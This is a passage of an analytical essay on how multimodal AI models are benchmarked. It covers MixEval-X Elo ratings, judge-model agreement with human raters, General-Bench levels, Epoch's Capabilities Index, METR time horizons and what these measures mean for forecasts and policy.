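The generation scores come from hundreds of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who compared the outputs of two models at a time. Ni and colleagues converted their choices into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each model a strength s and assumes that

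P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

An Elo rating is the same strength on a logarithmic scale, R = 400 × log₁₀(s) + a constant. Together, these give the usual Elo formula, in which a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64 percent of comparisons. Adding 500 points to both ratings would not change the prediction, so the formula does not measure how good either model is in absolute terms.

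These are the highest and lowest ratings in each medium, from the project page, MixEval-X (2024), with the share of votes that the formula predicts for the best model against the worst:

| Output | Highest | Lowest | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Flux, 1,054 | SDXL, 916 | 69% |
| Video | HotShot-XL, 1,024 | Show-1, 970 | 58% |
| Audio | AudioLDM 2, 1,034 | Magnet, 926 | 65% |

The average rating is about 999 in every medium, evidently by convention, so a typical model gets about 1,000 whether its output is excellent or terrible. The ratings therefore can't show whether one medium is more advanced than another. Flux, the best image generator, scored 1,054, and AudioLDM 2, the best sound generator, scored 1,034. Yet Ni and colleagues write that even AudioLDM 2 could not produce high-quality audio or follow the instructions effectively, and that the tasks were too hard for most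 of the audio models.

The difficulty lay partly in the tasks. One asks for a clear, firm voice explaining that people must pay certain fees within Russia, which requires intelligible speech, but developers had designed most of the seven generators for sound effects or music. The ratings also barely separate the leaders. AudioLDM 2 was 15 points ahead of the next two models, which corresponds to an expected 52 percent of the votes against either, and the margins of error overlap.

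A company deciding whether to add generated sound to a product therefore needs a measure besides Elo. It could ask raters whether each clip is usable, or include a professional recording among the candidates. A generator that won only 5 percent of comparisons with the recording would not be ready, even if it ranked far above other generators.

### Checking the rankings against people

Ni and colleagues report that MixEval-X rankings correlate with those of "real-world" evaluations at up to 0.98. They could check this only for questions about images, where two public voting sites had enough votes. The Spearman correlation, which compares the order of models in two rankings, was 0.981 with Vision Arena and 0.963 with the image section of Chatbot Arena. On the hard version of the benchmark, it was 0.945 and 0.95, respectively. They report no such comparison for the other seven combinations,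 because the voting sites either did not exist or had too few votes for stable rankings.

Even for images, the correlation is high partly because the models differ so much in ability. Their scores in the paper's main table range from 32 to 77 percent, and almost any reasonable test would put most of them in the right order. Developers care more about the top of the list, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 76.9 to 76.6. With 2,000 questions, the margin of error on each score is almost two points either way.

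The paper also shows that its items resemble the web questions more closely than other benchmarks do. This result is nearly guaranteed, because the researchers chose or wrote the items to match those questions and then measured the distance with the same general kind of embeddings. WildVision, a collection of questions that real users asked about images, provides better support because it also lies close to the web questions. This suggests that public web pages are a fair guide to what people ask about images, but it can't confirm the same for video or sound.

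Because hiring hundreds of voters is slow and expensive, Ni and colleagues tested whether judge models could replace them for images. They had versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini rate the generated pictures, and compared the ratings with the crowd's Elo scores. The judges' ratings correlated at 0.85 to 0.95 with one another, but only at 0.78, on average, with the crowd's scores. The average correlation with the crowd was 0.83 for the first pictures and 0.58 for the edited ones.

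The researchers suspect that the judges share a bias. Random variation in the votes is probably not the explanation, since the margins of error are about 15 points either way and the ratings span 138 points. However, the judges rated single pictures from 1 to 10, while the people chose between two. The GenArena study later found that a judge can agree much better with people when it compares pairs. The leaderboard also has only nine image generators, so a measured correlation of 0.78 is compatible with a true value from about 0.25 to 0.95. The difference between 78 and 85 percent is therefore weak evidence by itself.

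The result still matters to anyone who checks one judge model against another, because three judges with similar preferences can almost unanimously rank a generator first when most people would choose a different one.

### Should there be one standard?

The case for a shared standard is strongest in media with few good tests. Ni and colleagues hope that, with a shared standard, developers of audio or video models would work to the same level as developers of language models, and no medium would limit a model that handles several. A common protocol also removes some accidental differences. MixEval-X gives all models the same prompt format and replaces each source benchmark's grading code with a judge model, so a developer can no longer gain 20 points from a favorable fallback rule.

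Quality means different things in different media, so no single metric could cover all of them. A transcript has to contain the right words. According to Ni and colleagues, voters rewarded pictures for realism, which hurt DALL·E 3 HD despite its high quality, and punished videos for distorted faces. MixEval-X standardizes how tasks are chosen, and the researchers explicitly let users grade generated media with automatic metrics, judge models or people. This allows for the differences between media but gives up much of the benefit of a shared standard. If two teams used the same 200 image prompts, one with GPT-4o as the judge and the other with human voters, their scores would not be comparable.

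A single test also gives every developer the same target. When there are many benchmarks and a model has learned the quirks of one, its results on the others will usually reveal this. Ni and colleagues say they can refresh the understanding questions within minutes by drawing new web questions and adding new benchmarks to the pool, but they concede that this reduces contamination without eliminating it. A refresh only selects different items from public benchmarks, and a developer who trained on all 34 of the original benchmarks would have seen the new selection too.

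Errors in a shared grader would also be harder to notice. Researchers discovered GenEval's drift because they could compare its scores with human judgments and other tests. If every laboratory had used the same detector as the standard, they would all have counted a correctly drawn toothbrush as a bird.

Web questions do not represent all uses, either. People rarely post their X-rays, factory photographs or telephone calls on public pages with a question about them. Almost all of the items in MixEval-X are in English. The matching also ignores the images and sounds themselves, so a question such as "What is this?" could be matched with a photograph of anything. Ni and colleagues answer that there are hardly any large collections of real questions with their images or recordings, and that the text usually contains much of the information about a task. This is a reasonable defense of the method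 but not of using it alone, and they also write that other benchmarks remain useful for testing particular abilities.

These replies support a common core of tasks and common rules for reporting how a score was produced, but not replacing specialist tests, and a hospital or call center would still need its own.

### Adoption and rivals since 2024

Other researchers can easily run the understanding tests through LMMs-Eval, a harness for multimodal models that has supported them since December 2024, according to the code page of MixEval-X (2024). The MixEval-X code also lets a judge model grade generated images, but scoring generated video or sound requires human raters.

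The benchmark does not appear to have stayed current. In February 2026, the latest news on MixEval-X's project page was a year old, and the leaderboards listed no model released after 2024. An automatic pipeline makes new questions easier to produce, but somebody still has to run it, test new models and pay voters.

Developers also did not settle on a single test. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that accepts text, images, sound and video. Alibaba tested it on MMMU and MathVista for images, Video-MME and MVBench for video, and OmniBench for combinations of media. According to *Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026), almost all reports on recent frontier models leave out at least one medium, and none includes a test in which the model has to combine media in its output.

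Instead, the number of unified benchmarks has grown. MixEval-X was introduced as the first any-to-any benchmark based on real-world tasks, and FysicsWorld as the first unified benchmark for text, images, video and audio. *UniM* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers requests and replies that mix media freely, and its supplement (2026) also describes the benchmark as a first, with seven media including computer code and 3D objects. Each claim is defensible because each benchmark combines different features, but together the claims show how little the projects have converged.

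Patel and colleagues test whether a model chooses the right medium, which MixEval-X does not. MixEval-X fixes the output medium in advance, so a text-to-image task always calls for an image. Their Modality Maturity Index has 893 prompts whose wording implies what the reply should contain. In one, the user asks how to make chocolate chip cookies and mentions that a list of ingredients and a tutorial video would be nice.

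The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of returned media that the prompt called for) and recall (the share of requested media that the model returned). A text-only reply to the cookie request has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67, even if the recipe is wrong. Among five models, average scores ranged from 15.6 out of 100 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 34.9 for GPT-5.4. These scores mainly reflect which media the models could produce without extra tools, rather than the models' judgment.

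Once Patel and colleagues gave three models tools for making images, sound and video, the models produced enough output to grade for quality. A judge model using written criteria agreed with human raters on 70.8 percent of 1,499 judgments. Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.41. Automatic grading of generated media was still a weak point two years after MixEval-X.

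General-Bench, introduced by Fei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On Path to Multimodal Generalist*, takes almost the opposite approach to MixEval-X. Instead of selecting a small set of everyday questions, it collects as many tasks as possible. In slides for a talk of the same title, Fei (2025) counts 702 tasks and 325,876 examples in 29 subject areas, and also explains how the project combines the results into five levels:

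- **Level 1** is for specialist models, each built for a particular task.
- **Level 2** averages a general model's scores for understanding and generation.
- **Level 3** counts only scores that beat the best specialist's. If the specialist has 83, a score of 84 counts and a score of 82 does not.
- **Level 4** takes the harmonic mean of understanding and generation, 2UG / (U + G). A model with 60 and 20 gets 30, while one with 40 and 40 gets 40, although their ordinary averages are equal.
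- **Level 5** requires a model to beat language specialists at language tasks, as a sign that learning from other media has improved its language.

The harmonic mean is a sensible way to discourage lopsided models. The levels also avoid a weakness of HELM's win rates, because adding another general model doesn't change the other models' scores. However, a new specialist could change them. If it raised the best specialist result on a task from 83 to 85, a general model with 84 would lose its credit for that task even though it hadn't become worse.

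The higher levels are supposed to measure synergy, where learning one task or medium improves performance in another. A proper test would compare a model trained on both tasks with models trained on each one alone, much as the Meta and Oxford researchers did with their data mixtures. That is impractical for finished models, so the project treats a win over a specialist as evidence of synergy. General-Level's *Does higher performance across tasks indicate a stronger capability of MLLM* states this assumption. But a general model may win only because it is larger or the specialist is old. It may also benefit from synergy and still lose, since specialists usually train on the task's own data.

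Fei reports that few general models beat the specialists, most understand media better than they generate it, and none reached Level 5. These results fit the other evidence on models of the time, although the first depends heavily on how good the chosen specialists were.

Running all of General-Bench takes a capable model and considerable resources, so the organizers added seven leaderboards for single media or combinations of them, eight for understanding or generation in one medium, and many more for individual skills. Two models on different leaderboards may have no task in common, just as T5 and Anthropic's early model had none in common before HELM.

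## Putting different benchmarks on one scale: Epoch's index and METR's time horizons

Researchers can compare two models without running them on the same test, as long as something else connects the tests. The research group Epoch AI connects them through other models that were run on both. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own, uses the time people need for each task. Each group produces a single headline measure of AI progress, based mostly on text and code.

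### One ability value per model

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one value for ability, and gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent.

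ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ability of 150 has an expected score of 72 percent on ARC-AGI and 59 percent on WeirdML. To go from 20 to 80 percent, a model needs about 13 more points of ability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability better, but only within a narrow range of abilities.

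To see how the benchmarks are linked, suppose an old test and a new one both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50 percent on the old test, so its ability equals that test's difficulty. Model B scores 73 percent on the old test, which puts its ability about 10 points above A's. B scores 27 percent on the new test, so the new test's difficulty is about 10 points above B's ability. Model C takes only the new test and scores 50 percent, which puts it about 20 points above A, although A and C have no test in common. An average or a count of wins wouldn't allow this comparison. The comparison depends entirely on B, so if B's developer had trained B on the old test, C's estimated lead over A would be too large.

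In practice, many models link the benchmarks as B does. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the fit uses 59 benchmarks and currently gives scores for 264 models. Software estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, with an uncertainty range for each. Epoch AI then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score is meaningful only relative to other models' scores. The links are weakest at the top of the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, warns that the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

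Problems in the underlying scores also affect the fit. Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice results so that guessing earns zero, but this doesn't correct for questions a model can answer without looking at the image. If a model has several scores on a benchmark from different settings, Epoch AI uses the highest. Some scores come from developers, who may publish only favorable ones, and Epoch AI tries to offset this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

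Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index when it was released on November 9, 2026. The previous high was 169, for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra is about level with Fable 5.2. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equals roughly four months of progress.

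Small leads call for some caution because every refit can move the scores. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, three points below the later figure for the same model. A high score also doesn't guarantee good work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, neither the two leaders nor four other models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

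### Which media the index covers

Epoch AI lists the 59 benchmarks without saying which media they use. Going by how the benchmarks are designed, these are the ones that clearly involve something other than text and code:

| Role of other media | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Images are the main input | GeoBench (finding where a photograph was taken), VPCT (predicting how objects in a picture will move), OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer from screenshots) |
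| Some questions come with images | Humanity's Last Exam, ScienceQA |
| Some jobs involve media files | GDPval, Remote Labor Index |
| Questions about sound or video are the main content | None identified |
| The benchmark is a test of image, sound or video generation | None identified |

This makes four benchmarks that mainly test the use of images, and eight that involve other media at all. The count could be off by a few. BALROG, a collection of games, has versions with and without images, and the list doesn't show which one Epoch AI uses. Some of the newest benchmarks may also include images. People see the ARC-AGI puzzles as pictures, but models usually get them as rows of numbers.

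GDPval and the Remote Labor Index consist of professional and freelance jobs, and some of the finished work may be a design or a video clip. Generated media can therefore affect Epoch's index slightly, but only as part of a grade for a whole job, whereas GenEval and votes between two pictures judge the images themselves. Epoch's index also leaves out MMMU and the audio suites.

One reason is that the formula needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI left out Elo ratings such as those of WebDev Arena, where people vote on web pages built by models. This requirement also excludes most human preference ratings of pictures, sound and video, as well as FID, which has no upper limit. It doesn't explain why the index omits MMMU, MMAU and GenEval, which produce percentages. A standalone image generator could not get an index score anyway, because a model needs results on at least four of the benchmarks.

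Based on this count, a rise in the index is mainly evidence of progress in text, code and work on a computer. It is weak evidence about images and hardly any about sound, video or generated media. The count does not show that those abilities are improving more slowly. It also doesn't give the exact influence of images on the index, because benchmarks carry different weights and few models have been tested on all of them.

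### Do abilities rise together?

The omission would matter less if models that are good at one thing were usually good at everything else. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks from a set of 17 (15 by another count in the same analysis). The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. These correlations are a reasonable argument for using a single number. However, some pairs had only five models in common, and old and new models will rank in the same order on almost any test.

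But the categories were math, coding, reasoning and "other", and a strong correlation between math and coding is little evidence about speech. Even among these categories, the ranking of models can change. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the math version of the index, but scored 164 on the software engineering version, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

The gap between text and voice on the VERA benchmark is only weak evidence against the idea of one general ability, because it came from comparing different models. The voice model might well have had a low index score too, which could explain the gap even if a model's abilities in text and speech go together.

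Scores on two benchmarks can be strongly correlated despite a large gap between them, because a correlation reflects how the models are ordered, not how high they score. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 percent on written questions and 30, 20 and 10 percent on the same questions in speech. The rank correlation is perfect, even though each model scores 60 points lower in speech.

For the same reason, adding speech benchmarks to the index might not reveal the problem. If every model did equally badly on them, the fit would assign those benchmarks a high difficulty and barely change the models' estimated abilities. A separate speech index would have the same weakness if Epoch AI built it like its math and software indexes, which it puts on the same scale as the general index. It would show which models are unusually good at speech for their general ability, but not how far speech lags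 behind text. To measure that gap, researchers need the same questions in both forms or an independent measure of difficulty.

### Measuring tasks in human time

METR's yardstick is human working time. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. The model's own working time doesn't count. The formula resembles Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty:

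chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the model's horizon, and β determines how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At METR's average β of about 0.6, a model with a 100-minute horizon has a 77 percent chance of completing a 25-minute task and a 35 percent chance of completing a 200-minute one.

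The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can check the results. METR paid skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. After updating its task suite, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019.

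Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

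### Horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, almost entirely with published scores. Where scores were available for individual tasks or for groups of easy and hard tasks, METR estimated both h and β. Where only an overall score was available, it assumed β was 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score. It also corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests.

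Time horizons for software, science questions, contest math and competitive programming were 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, where a model operates programs or websites, were 40 to 100 times shorter. They grew about as fast but were roughly two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

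Poor vision may be only part of the reason for the short horizons in computer use. In a sample of 550 failures on OSWorld, more than 75 percent involved inaccurate mouse clicks, which suggests that vision matters. But METR found a similarly short horizon on WebArena, where models received the code of the web page instead of a picture of it. Either something else about operating a computer was also hard for the models, or the estimates were too rough to compare.

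METR could not calculate a meaningful horizon for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4 percent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slope would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this would not be evidence that the model could do 16 hours of human work. A person can skip to the relevant scene, so a question about a long video may take no more steps than one about a short clip.

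To check whether irrelevant footage explained this, METR ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which marks the video segments each question depends on. The length of those segments also made almost no difference to the score. Another possible explanation is that models answered many of the questions without using the video, as they do with some image and audio benchmarks, but METR did not test them with the video removed.

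The human times behind these results are a weak point. One METR researcher estimated times for a math benchmark by attempting 28 problems, and for competitive programming from memories of preparing for job interviews. The OSWorld times are demonstration lengths, adjusted for people's 72 percent success rate. OSWorld had only overall scores, so its β is an assumption. METR calls the individual results noisy and trusts the overall pattern more. That is fair for the rough size of the gaps but not for small differences in growth. None of the nine benchmarks tests speech, other sound or media generation.

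METR has kept updating its software measure, but its page on time horizons, last changed in May 2026, still refers readers to the 2025 comparison for other domains. By then, measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because METR had too few long tasks. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update focused on AI research and development, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The update broadens the measure to include work that takes judgment, but doesn't extend it to other media.

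The 2025 levels for computer use are out of date. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores can't be converted into time horizons without data on how long the new tasks take humans. If Fithian's result also holds for computer use, which nobody has tested, part of the growth from a two-minute horizon would have been comparatively easy.

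### Forecasting from a mostly textual trend

Forecasters rely heavily on these measures. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the team behind the AI 2027 scenario considers METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report and draws policy lessons from it.

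Some forecasters also convert one measure into the other. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, or almost five doublings. At that rate, its horizon would be about 64 hours, compared with 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. That is four times the longest horizon METR could measure reliably in May. The agreement between the two measures is also less impressive than it looks, because METR's time horizons are one of the 59 benchmarks in the index.

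Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such conversions with OpenAI's and Google's figures for internal research tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This suggests that the trend transfers badly to other work in text and code, and there is even less reason to expect it to transfer to telephone calls. It doesn't prove that METR's measurements are wrong, because real research is messier than METR's tasks.

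Relying on these measures could mislead governments about when to expect systems that use several media and how to regulate them. A government that used the index to plan for automated answering of emergency calls could expect reliable systems too early, since a model can reason well and still ignore a caller's crying. It could also act too late if it regulated only models above a certain index score or time horizon. Such a rule could miss programs that clone voices or make convincing fake photographs, because they may have neither measurement. Transformer and foxphilip show that people use METR's chart for forecasts and policy, but not that anyone has made either of these mistakes.

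Forecasters interested in voice agents could start from a benchmark that tests them directly, such as τ-Voice. It has a short record of results and uses simulated customers, but its tasks are telephone calls.
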